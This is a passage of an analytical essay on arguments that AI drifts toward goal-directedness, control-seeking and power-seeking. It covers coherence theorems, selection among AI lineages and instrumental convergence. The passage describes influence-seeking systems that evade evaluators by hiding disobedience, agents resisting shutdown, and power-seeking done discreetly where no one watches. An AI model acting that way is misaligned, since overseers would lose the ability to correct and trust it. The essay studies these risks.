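The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour could score higher. By this standard, the left-turner in the maze is a perfect maximiser, even while it is standing at the new wall, and so is a robot that twitches at random. An observer who knows only that a system maximises some utility function therefore cannot predict what it will do or conclude that it is goal-directed.

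The construction works because the theorem puts no limit on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is who owns what at one moment, the agent that traded its way back to A has lost three euros. But an outcome can also be a whole history, and the agent may have wanted exactly that series of trades. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home; the airline has not pumped them for money, because they wanted the trip.

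*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes training language models with penalties for incoherence that fall to zero whenever some set of beliefs and preferences could explain a model's behaviour. The paper notes that coherence does not restrict what the model's objective is, so the penalties can only supplement other training signals. A developer could apply them without pushing the model towards any particular goal.

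In a discussion of Grace's essay, Shah explained that he was rejecting a narrower claim than many readers assumed, the inference from "this agent is superintelligent" to "this agent must care about things". He thought the rest of the argument works if one assumes from the start that the agent cares about fairly simple things. He expected that powerful AI probably would care about things, but did not find it obvious. He could imagine superintelligent expert systems that did not, and he doubted that the language model GPT-3 could accurately be described as caring about things.

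### Coherence as a force

Grace accepted Shah's construction but not the conclusion that coherence predicts nothing, because an argument can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also pointed out that an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it.

She compares two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple are enjoying sitting there. The second couple are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, but they will probably drive off once they settle their disagreement. Similarly, a creature that twitches because its urges conflict might change if it could notice the conflict and do something about it.

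Her more realistic example is a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the membership to evenings. The user ends up paying $6 for something worse than the original $5 deal. Perhaps the assistant wanted this sequence. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently each time, its own preferences give it a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and a more consistent rival might replace it.

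Grace offered some guesses about where such changes would lead:

- A reformed system will usually resemble the original but with less conflict. If it is unsure whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a wish to ride a dolphin.
- The reformed system will waste less and so have more effect on the world. A company that alternates between three chief executives with different plans spends much of its effort undoing earlier work.
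- Reform will rarely produce anything like the twitching robot, because AI systems that have preferences probably start with ordinary ones, about things such as money, points and clicks.

Together these would make systems more goal-directed on average. Grace presented them as plausible hypotheses, and nobody has derived them from the expected-utility theorem.

### How strong is the force?

In the discussion, Grace and Shah narrowed their disagreement by distinguishing two senses of having goals. A system weakly has goals if it at least sometimes has some sort of drive towards something, and strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence gives a system that weakly has goals a reason to become one that strongly has them. He found the earlier step, from being intelligent to weakly having goals, less convincing.

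Neither of them knew how strong the force was. Grace thought that it probably vanishes for systems with no goals at all. It might become substantial as soon as a system has any goals, in which case a trained model with a few stray preferences would be liable to drift a long way. Or it might stay weak until the system is already close to being a perfect maximiser, in which case the model would stay roughly where training left it.

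Humans provide some evidence that the pressure toward consistency can be weak. As Grace noted, people still make the inconsistent Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. An experiment by Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suggests that ignorance is not the main reason. The researchers asked people which axioms they accepted and which gambles they preferred, then let them revise conflicting answers. Among the patterns with a clear interpretation, about 70 percent of the violations were intentional and 30 percent were mistakes. The researchers could classify almost half of the participants, and 52 percent of those rejected the axioms as a standard for their choices.

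Someone who understands an axiom and rejects it has no reason of their own to conform to it. This weakens the prediction that intelligent agents will make themselves more consistent. Outside pressure still applies, because an agent can lose money in a market through an inconsistency it endorses.

An agent that wants to reform also has to decide which preference to give up. The agent with circular preferences could reverse its preference for C over A. But it would then pay a euro to exchange C for A, and by its current preferences A is worse. Every way of breaking the circle has this drawback. Grace left open whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform, but assumed for the sake of argument that it often would.

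The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a more basic doubt in the same discussion. Grace's reply depends on preferences that exist inside a system, separate from its behaviour, but nobody has a satisfactory account of these. When she tried to describe them, she fell back on the actions a system tends to produce. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. Health points obviously have something to do with health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor could not use them to design an artificial liver.

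Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that proving doctors should ration care using something like health points would still be a major advance. Ngo agreed that it could help with rationing, but he worried about people using utilities to reason about how a mind works inside, where the concept may not apply. If he is right, the claim that systems move towards maximising expected utility is not yet precise enough to test on a neural network, although researchers can still test whether a model's choices are consistent.

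### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The coherence argument also needs a link between the four conditions and losing money, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not provide. The philosopher Elliott Thornley made this criticism in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which examined the results that AI safety writers had cited and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk following dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which are about bets that lose money whatever happens, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky considered the real argument, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

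An agent can also maximise expected utility and still choose a dominated option. Leonard Savage's version of the expected-utility theorem derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. According to *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, an agent that faces a countably infinite set of possible states cannot satisfy all of Savage's axioms and also respect strict dominance.

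Thornley focused on completeness, which rules out what he calls preferential gaps. An agent has a preferential gap when it lacks a preference between two things but is not indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg.

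A money pump can work on agents with gaps in their preferences. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it might swap them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it might then swap the album for the egg, leaving it a dollar poorer. But the agent could have refused either swap without going against any preference.

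Thornley's remedy is for the agent never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent may keep the album but may not accept the egg alone. This rule blocks every money pump of this kind. Thornley also showed that the rule never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices.

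To prove this, suppose the agent turns down X in order to choose later between Y and Z. Because it looks ahead, it does this only if at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires it to choose Z. That would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then X would be better than Y and Y better than Z, so both would be worse than X, and the agent would not have turned X down.

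Much of the rest of the argument depends on completeness. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave money-pump arguments for all four conditions, but Thornley points out that the arguments for the other three assume completeness. Some writers think independence is dispensable as well. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that agents can drop it without becoming exploitable, and that the agents most stable under reflection may be the ones that violate it. In the coin-flip pump, for example, a person who decides on the $5 million gamble beforehand and keeps to that plan never pays the second penny.

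Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem. Let A(w, v) be the amount an agent would pay to move from world w to world v, and suppose that no circular route makes it pay more than it receives. If A(1, 2) and A(2, 3) are both positive, then A(3, 1) must be negative, since otherwise the route 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 would be a money pump. Thornley accepted the proof but said it rules out only circular preferences, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah had acknowledged that the set-up implicitly assumes completeness, because A gives a number for every pair of worlds. In the end they agreed on the mathematics but not on whether earlier writers had made a serious error. Shah still thought the important missing premise was that the AI has goals at all.

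Another reply is based on missed gains rather than sure losses. An agent might value two goods, have no exchange rate between them, and refuse any trade that would leave it with less of either. Suppose a coin flip will decide whether it is offered ten units of the first good for one of the second, or ten of the second for one of the first. It would refuse either offer on its own. But if it commits beforehand to accepting whichever comes, it expects to gain 4.5 units of each. An agent that makes many such commitments will behave more and more as if it had an exchange rate. So there may be some pressure towards completeness even though Thornley's rule prevents the losses. The strength of this pressure depends on how often such opportunities arise and whether the agent can bind itself in advance.

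### Will AI avoid exploitation?

Even a proof that incoherent agents are exploitable would not show that AI systems will be coherent, because a system might remain exploitable. Adam Bales, who co-wrote the 2024 review of arguments for catastrophic risk, argues this in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, and Harris outlines his reasons in *Summary*. Companies face fierce competition, but many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Animals tend to choose more consistently than humans do, so greater intelligence does not automatically bring greater consistency.

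Bales argues that immunity to money pumps is worth less than it seems. It has no value if nobody tries to exploit the agent, and it does not protect the agent from someone who knows more about the stock market. It also takes a lot of computation. For example, if an inconsistency costs an agent three euros whenever someone exploits it, and this happens once in a thousand decisions, the average loss is 0.3 cents per decision. If the computation needed to check for the inconsistency costs one cent per decision, the agent loses more by checking than it saves.

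Bales finds a weakness in the continuity condition too. An agent that violates it might pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small chance of something better. This looks odd, but it does not guarantee a loss, and it may even be reasonable when the stakes are extremely high. So a system could avoid exploitation completely and still not maximise expected utility. Bales also shares Shah's view that knowing a system maximises some utility function does not help predict its behaviour.

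His conclusion is compatible with a force like the one Grace describes. AI systems may approximately avoid exploitation where they are likely to encounter it, such as when dealing with people and other agents. That would make a system consistent in its frequent, high-stakes decisions and leave it inconsistent elsewhere.

### What a theorem about drift would have to show

The existing theorems describe preferences that have no conflicts left. They do not include a rule for revising preferences, the passage of time, or the resources needed to remove conflicts. A theorem that supported the drift claim would need all three. It would start with a broad class of partly coherent systems, including ones like those that training produces, and specify how the systems or their developers revise the systems' preferences. It would then have to prove that most of these systems keep becoming more consistent,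 even past the point where removing another conflict uses more resources than it saves.

The argument would also have to show that the resulting preferences concern the wider world, which is harder. If systems usually still resemble their earlier selves after becoming more consistent, as Grace suggests, then a coding assistant that weighs speed against correctness inconsistently will come to weigh them consistently, but it need not start to care what happens after the program is finished. Language models could likewise become more consistent as they became more capable without coming to care about anything beyond their tasks.

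Training can partly fill this gap. A grader that scores results will penalise a system for going in circles, so a preference for doing so is unlikely to survive. But training discourages only waste that lowers the score, and the score depends only on the results the grader measures. Handling many tasks at once might lead a system to care about more than those results. To divide time, money and computing power between tasks without waste, it would need consistent rates for trading one against another, like the hospital administrator's price per life. A proof that such a system comes to value outcomes beyond its tasks would give the drift claim the mechanism it lacks. The argument would not hold in general if, under realistic rules of revision, systems typically became fully consistent about their tasks but remained indifferent to everything else.

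## The argument that competition favours control-seekers

Even if every training run produced the system its developers wanted, competition could change which systems get used. Companies choose which models to run, customers choose which companies to pay, and developers build the next generation from whatever succeeded. This is also an optimisation process, but it acts on a population of systems and firms instead of on the numbers inside one network. Several writers argue that it favours AI that works with less and less human supervision, and eventually AI that gains influence while people lose it.

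### Why tools might lose to agents

One proposal for avoiding dangerous AI is to build only tools, which work out answers and leave people to act on them. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replied that such tools would lose out to agents, which carry out the actions themselves.

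Part of the argument is that human review slows decisions down. Suppose a program and a human reviewer each need one second for a decision. Removing the reviewer would double the speed. If the program becomes a hundred times faster, a reviewed decision still takes 1.01 seconds, and removing the reviewer would make decisions about 100 times faster. So the faster the AI becomes, the more a firm gains by removing the person, even one who sometimes catches a mistake. People also add mistakes of their own. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that by about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

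The essay also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can act as a tool by only answering questions, so with enough training it should do at least as well. It can do better because it can choose which data to collect, which parts of a problem to examine and how long to think. Models like R1, which learned mostly from fixed text, were some evidence against this, but newer models like Beam fit the claim better.

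Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once may slow the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". That pressure favours agents, but an agent that books flights need not seek control of anything. Companies also build agents deliberately rather than by drift. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI labs are trying to build them because users want them. But the share of the economy that runs without human approval results from many separate purchases, and nobody decides what it should be.

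### The conditions for natural selection

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that such purchases amount to natural selection, which will influence which AI systems people copy even while people oversee development. He relied on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out:

- Variation: members of the population differ from one another.
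- Inheritance: later members resemble the ones they descend from.
- Differences in fitness: some variants leave more descendants than others.

AI systems meet all three conditions, at least loosely. Companies offer many different models. A copy of a model is identical to the original, and developers often train new models on the outputs of old ones. Some models run as millions of copies while others disappear. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, add that model lineages compete for computing power, capital and attention, and that none of this requires any system to intend to reproduce.

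Hendrycks expects the process to favour selfish systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers can be selfish without thinking about itself. Animals also evolve altruism, but mostly towards relatives or partners who can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts either condition would hold between people and AI systems that surpass them.

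Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, however. Racehorses, seed potatoes and brands of soap all meet them, and meeting them does not determine which traits will spread. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, therefore treats natural selection as a matter of degree. In its purest form, each individual inherits its traits from one or two parents, changes are small, and nobody plans them. AI development differs in all three ways, because companies borrow ideas from one another, new versions can differ greatly from old ones, and engineers have some idea of what their changes will do.

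### The Price equation

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the effect of selection from the effect of everything else that changes a population:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

For a population of firms, the terms are as follows:

- z is the amount of some trait that a firm has, such as the fraction of its decisions that it leaves to AI. Δz̄ is the change in the average of z over one round, such as a year.
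- w is the firm's fitness, here the factor by which it grows in the round, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the selection term. It is positive if firms that delegate more tend to grow faster.
- E(w Δz) is the transmission term. It is the average change in the trait within each firm, weighted by the firm's growth. It is negative if firms take decisions back from their AI systems.

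If a firm either has the trait or lacks it, and no firm changes, the second term is zero and the equation reduces to the selection rule. The equation is true of any population by definition, so it cannot show that AI will become more controlling. It does show that people who disagree about this should measure whether systems with more control spread faster, and how much people change the systems, or their use of them, over the same period.

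### How fast delegation would spread

Suppose firms that delegate to optimising agents start with one tenth of a market and grow 8 percent a year, while the others grow 5 percent. In the first year the selection term is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.0027. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.053 gives a rise in market share of about 0.26 percentage points. The ratio of delegating firms to the others starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.08 ÷ 1.05 each year, so they reach half the market after

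ln 9 ÷ ln(1.08 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 78 years

If they grow 30 percent a year instead, they need only about 10 years. Whether laws and institutions have time to adapt therefore depends on the size of the advantage.

The transmission term can reverse the result, because accidents, lawsuits or new rules may lead some delegating firms to return to human decision-making. In the slower case, if 1 percent of them do so each year, delegation levels off at 64 percent of the market. If more than 2.8 percent do, delegation disappears. A fault in a model that many firms use could have the same effect, since it could harm them all at once.

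| | 8% growth against 5% | 30% growth against 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for delegating firms to reach half the market | 78 years | 10 years |
| Share switching back each year above which delegation dies out | 2.8% | 19% |
| Loss of size, once a decade, that cancels the advantage | 25% | 88% |

Modest safeguards are enough to stop delegation when its advantage is small, but only a disaster or a ban would stop it when the advantage is large.

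Transmission can also make delegation spread faster. If 2 percent of the other firms copied the delegating firms each year, copying would add about 1.8 percentage points to the delegating firms' share in the first year, seven times as much as selection adds in the slower case. Real firms copy successful rivals, so the estimate of 78 years is probably too long even if the growth rates are right. At the opposite extreme, *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (Farzulla, 2026) describes a population of two types in which 99 percent of each type's successors belong to the second type. The first type then settles at 1 percent of the population, however large its fitness advantage.

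If every firm in a market delegated to agents, people could still remain in charge, as long as owners could give their agents new instructions or switch them off. The drift claim therefore requires a further argument that control moves from people to the agents.

### From delegation to loss of control

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that some of the behaviours tried out in training would be influence-seeking patterns, which tend to preserve and expand their own influence. Like schemers, they would score well because doing what the developers reward is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would come across them. Once they were common in companies, governments and infrastructure, removing them would require checks that could tell them apart from honest ones. These checks would work only if the people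 or programs running them understood more than the systems being inspected. Otherwise, they would remove the clumsy influence-seekers and leave the skilled ones. He feared that the failure would become obvious only in a crisis, such as a war or a major cyberattack, when many automated systems stopped cooperating.

This extends the problem of the schemer from a single model to a whole society. Lo and Zhao reach a related result in a formal model, where penalties make AI lineages comply only if they are strong enough to deter open disobedience but not so strong that lineages do better by hiding it. Suppose that, before any penalties, a lineage loses 3 units of growth by complying, 5 by hiding its disobedience, and none by disobeying openly. Evaluators catch 80 percent of open disobedience, never catch the hidden kind, and wrongly penalise 10 percent of compliant systems. With a penalty of 2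 units, a lineage loses least by disobeying openly. With a penalty of 10, it loses least by complying, at an average of 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 units. With a penalty of 30, complying loses it 6 units, so it does better by hiding its disobedience and losing 5. Reducing wrongful penalties would widen the range of penalties under which lineages comply.

Unlike Christiano's argument, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, does not depend on AI systems that seek influence. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they have needed people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI can fill these roles better or more cheaply, institutions that replace people will tend to outcompete those that don't, and people will lose their leverage. The losses would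 reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer depended on workers could use their wealth to influence the state, and a state that no longer depended on taxes from wages would have less reason to resist.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class such outcomes as systemic risks, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* is weaker where people have influence that doesn't depend on their work. Retired people, for instance, keep considerable influence through votes and savings. But they live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and nobody knows whether voting and property rights would protect a population in which hardly anyone's work was needed.

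### The domestication objection

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's broad sense includes dog breeding, but in the sense that makes selfishness likely, nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Domestication depends on who controls reproduction, and by this test AI is thoroughly domesticated, since people decide what to build. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself and competing in the wild. People can also be expected to reject systems that show signs of deceit or a hunger for power.

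*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that selecting AI for usefulness makes it submissive and sycophantic rather than dominant. On this view, the danger is that AI will reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions, not that it will try to rule them.

Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous, because some breeders want fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI. They also consider an AI system that understands the breeders' criteria and conceals its selfishness. They reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so concealment cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is right about selection alone, which never creates the first example of a trait. But the training process described earlier might produce the first selfish system, and competition would then only have to spread the trait. Boudry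 and Friederich are harder to answer when they argue that selfishness could build up gradually over many generations of AI only if developers failed at every stage to notice it and breed against it.

### Whether competing breeders can choose

Hendrycks's side replies that breeders who compete may not be free to choose. A company might prefer an agent that asks permission, but if its rivals' agents don't ask, it may have to use agents like theirs or shrink. In the faster version of the market example, firms that refuse to delegate fall from 90 percent of the market to 11 percent in 20 years. Their preferences then have little effect on what the typical AI system is like.

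Boudry and Friederich answer that competition doesn't always reward recklessness. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures that came to light led to expensive settlements and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, under strict regulation. In Price equation terms, customers and regulators made the covariance between danger and growth negative.

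The comparison works best for harms that are visible and fall on the company's own customers, such as a plane crash. When a firm hands over one more decision to an agent, it gets the whole gain, while any loss of human influence is slight and spread over everyone. Customers therefore have little reason to pay more for an agent that leaves people in control, unless agents that don't are also less reliable. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences. AI has so many uses that regulators may not be able to list the ways it can fail, and engineers do not understand its inner workings as they understand a reactor's. They see no reason why either difference should favour selfishness in particular. For most of history, breeders worked without knowledge of genes, and some of their potatoes turned out poisonous, but this did not produce plants that sought power.

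In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control the reproduction of AI systems, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the systems reproduce without human control. They argue that breeding can go wrong because developers do not fully understand these complex systems and have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare, catastrophic failures. Making systems more controllable also tends to make them less useful, which gives breeders a reason to accept the risk. A system that deceives people might then gain the means to copy itself, which would turn the breeder scenario into the ecosystem one.

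Both sides agree that the ecosystem scenario would be dangerous. Boudry (2026), in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, thinks the world is further from it than Müller and his co-authors suggest. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators will have little use for the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. A good start would be to record which models developers withdraw and why. If companies regularly withdrew profitable systems for taking too much control, AI would be domesticated in the sense that matters. If such systems kept spreading after developers knew about the problem, that would strongly support Hendrycks's argument.

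### What selection by human reward can teach

If people do remain in control of reproduction, AI will tend to acquire whatever conduct they reward. *Alignment by Socialization* applies its model of lineages, in which all copies face the same conditions and only rewarded ones have successors, to an agent that must choose between completing a task and keeping a rule, as when a user asks it to share a sensitive document. Suppose people reward the task in 80 percent of rounds and the rule in the other 20 percent. If a share f of the copies choose the task, the lineage's long-run growth rate is, apart from a constant,

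0.8 × ln f + 0.2 × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 0.8. Each copy then earns a reward in 68 percent of rounds, less than the 80 percent it would earn by always choosing the task, but a lineage whose copies all chose the task would die out the first time people rewarded following the rule instead. In the fastest-growing lineage, the share of copies choosing each action therefore equals the share of rounds in which people reward it. If people never reward breaking the rule, the fastest-growing lineage has no rule-breakers. Selection by people can teach both compromises and firm rules without anyone writing them down.

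Other rewards can undo the lesson. Suppose a learning agent starts out equally likely to keep or break a rule, and then goes through 100 rounds in which people reward keeping it. Its chance of breaking the rule falls to about 1 percent. Developers then train it further with an automated scorer that checks only whether the task was completed. After n such rounds, the chance of a violation is

(1 + n) ÷ (102 + n)

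The chance that any one decision breaks a rule takes 100 rounds to reach one half, but an evaluator who checks one decision per round will more likely than not see a violation within the first 12. In experiments with small neural networks, a network that kept training on its whole history broke rules about 12 percent of the time after some 21 rounds of task-only reward in each situation. Networks that trained only on their newest experience broke them more than 97 percent of the time after three or four rounds.

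The growth result depends on all copies having the same luck. If each copy's reward varied independently, always choosing the task would be the best policy, and selection would eliminate the rule-keepers. The model also assumes that agents can't deceive or influence the people who reward them, so it doesn't address Christiano's worry. It does clarify the domestication argument: the docility people breed into AI lasts only as long as they and their automated tests keep rewarding it.

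Lo and Zhao examine whether people would keep doing so. In their model, helpful AI systems spend some of their resources on people, while self-directed systems spend everything on copying themselves. If helpful systems only make humanity richer, every lineage benefits, including the self-directed ones, and helpfulness dies out. Helpfulness survives if people respond selectively. Copies that share weights and infrastructure can all fail together, and if people restore the helpful lineages first, being helpful protects a lineage against such failures.

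This works only if people can identify the helpful systems well enough and if AI continues to need their help. Competition can erode both conditions. Lineages may do better by developing their own means of recovery, and a growing AI population can spread a limited supply of human help too thinly to matter. Evaluating AI burdens those who do it, while everyone shares the benefits, so selection among people favours those who leave the work to others. Some helpfulness may persist but be too little to prevent human decline. If AI can't restore itself, however, a shrinking human population leaves it more exposed to failures, which reduce its numbers and therefore the harm it does to people. Under the model's assumptions, AI that remains dependent in this way cannot drive humanity to extinction.

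## The argument that most goals lead to seeking power

The third step of the drift claim is that having goals gives AI systems reason to seek power. This step depends on the instrumental convergence thesis. Competition, by contrast, could spread control-seeking AI even if no system wanted control.

### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom argued that some means help with so many goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates include survival, resources, better reasoning and keeping one's goals unchanged. For example, a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal to making as few as possible, since the change would probably lead to fewer paperclips. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives a simpler example from Atari games, where staying alive helps both a program whose goal is to finish the game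 and one whose only goal is to find new experiences.

The inference also works in reverse. The wiki article *instrumental convergence* gives the example of someone finding a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. Even without knowing what the machine was for, the finder could conclude that technologically advanced aliens had built it, because such parts would be useful for so many purposes.

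Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, connects the thesis with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which something is necessary only for achieving a given end. A saw, for example, has to be hard to cut wood. People give an AI system its ends, and if those ends take a long time to achieve, the system will need certain conditions to hold along the way. Fourie concludes that people should expect to manage the tendency to seek such conditions rather than eliminate it.

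### Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote little about power as such. Later writers used it as a general term for survival, resources and the other items on their lists, and made it central to the case for catastrophic risk. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a leading version, due to Joe Carlsmith, as six claims about the period up to 2070:

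1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems, whose goals are the ones people want them to have, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
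6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports two of these claims. One is that misaligned systems will seek power, because power helps with so many goals. The other is that alignment is hard, partly because it is difficult to find a useful goal that power would not help achieve. Carlsmith wrote that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", so a system with problematic objectives will generally have an incentive to gain it, other things being equal. They may not be equal, because seeking power can use up resources, carry risks or conflict with the system's other goals.

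### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

Suppose an agent must choose between shutting down, which leads to a single outcome, and staying on, which lets it settle permanently in any of three others. It can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown comes first in six of these rankings, so the agent does best by staying on in the other 18. If nothing is known about the agent's ranking, the chance that it does best by staying on is three in four. If staying on led to a choice of 99 outcomes instead of three, the chance would be 99 in 100.

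Alex Turner, who disputed the idea that trained systems pursue reward, had earlier proved a general version of this with four colleagues. They worked with Markov decision processes, a standard model of reinforcement learning in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps in the future count for γ to the power t. The power of a state s is

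Power(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can get from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. Subtracting R(s) limits power to what the agent can still influence. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose rewards in the small example are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw, and staying on has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

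The theorem does not require rewards of this kind. It compares two sets of possible futures, where one set "contains a copy" of the other if relabelling some states makes the second fit inside the first. In the example, relabelling shutdown as one of the other outcomes is enough. Any assignment of rewards to states yields a collection of reward functions when the rewards are swapped among the states in every possible way. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves that at least as many of these reward functions favour the action leading to the larger set as favour the action leading to the smaller one. This holds at every discount rate, provided that no other action leads to the states concerned.

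An agent that values shutdown at 3 and the other three outcomes at 2, 1 and 0 would shut down. But 18 of the 24 ways of assigning those values to the four outcomes would produce an agent that stays on. The theorem is about all 24 agents as a group, which matters in the dispute over what it predicts.

Turner and his colleagues proved that keeping options open is usually optimal, and that shutdown, in most models, leaves an agent only one option. They conjectured but did not prove that agents who care enough about the long run would also accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

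### From optimal agents to trained ones

Trained networks are not optimal, and companies do not pick the networks' rewards at random. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli addressed the first problem in a 2022 paper, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*. They showed that the result needs only a "retargetable" way of making decisions, meaning one that would lead to different outcomes if someone changed its goal or another of its settings. Agents that settle for good-enough outcomes or make frequent mistakes can be retargetable. The agent that always turns left in the maze is not, because it has no setting that would make it go anywhere else.

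In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assumed that an agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training, and then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or continue. Training places no limits on the value of outcomes that never came up. Changing the goal to favour one of those outcomes over shutdown would therefore leave the agent's training rewards unchanged. This makes the agent retargetable in the required sense, and they concluded that it is likely to avoid shutdown.

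Teaching the agent to value shutdown would weaken the effect without necessarily removing it. Suppose training makes the agent value shutdown more than 90 percent of outcomes, and new outcomes have independent random values. If the agent can reach three new outcomes by staying on, the chance that at least one beats shutdown is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. With 30, the chance is about 96 percent.

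The weak point in Krakovna and Kramar's result is the assumption that new outcomes have random values. A network that has learned to accept shutdown in thousands of situations will probably generalise this to a new one in some way, as networks do with most of what they learn. Belrose and Pope's objection to counting goals also applies here, since training may strongly favour some of the goals that fit the data over others. The result shows that a trained network could still avoid shutdown, but how likely this is depends on how the network generalises.

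Developers could also penalise power-seeking whenever they see it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that this could backfire. Seeking power often produces useful results that earn reward, so a system might learn to do it discreetly or only where nobody is watching closely.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad's main criticism is that the phrase "instrumental convergence" covers three claims of increasing strength:

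- Goal realisation: some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal realisation does not imply goal pursuit, because agents usually have several goals. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Goal pursuit does not imply catastrophe either. Most people want a salary, few would steal on a large scale, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control of humanity. Many would not want such control even if they expected to succeed. Carlsmith's argument depends on the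 catastrophic version, so defending either weaker claim is not enough to support it.

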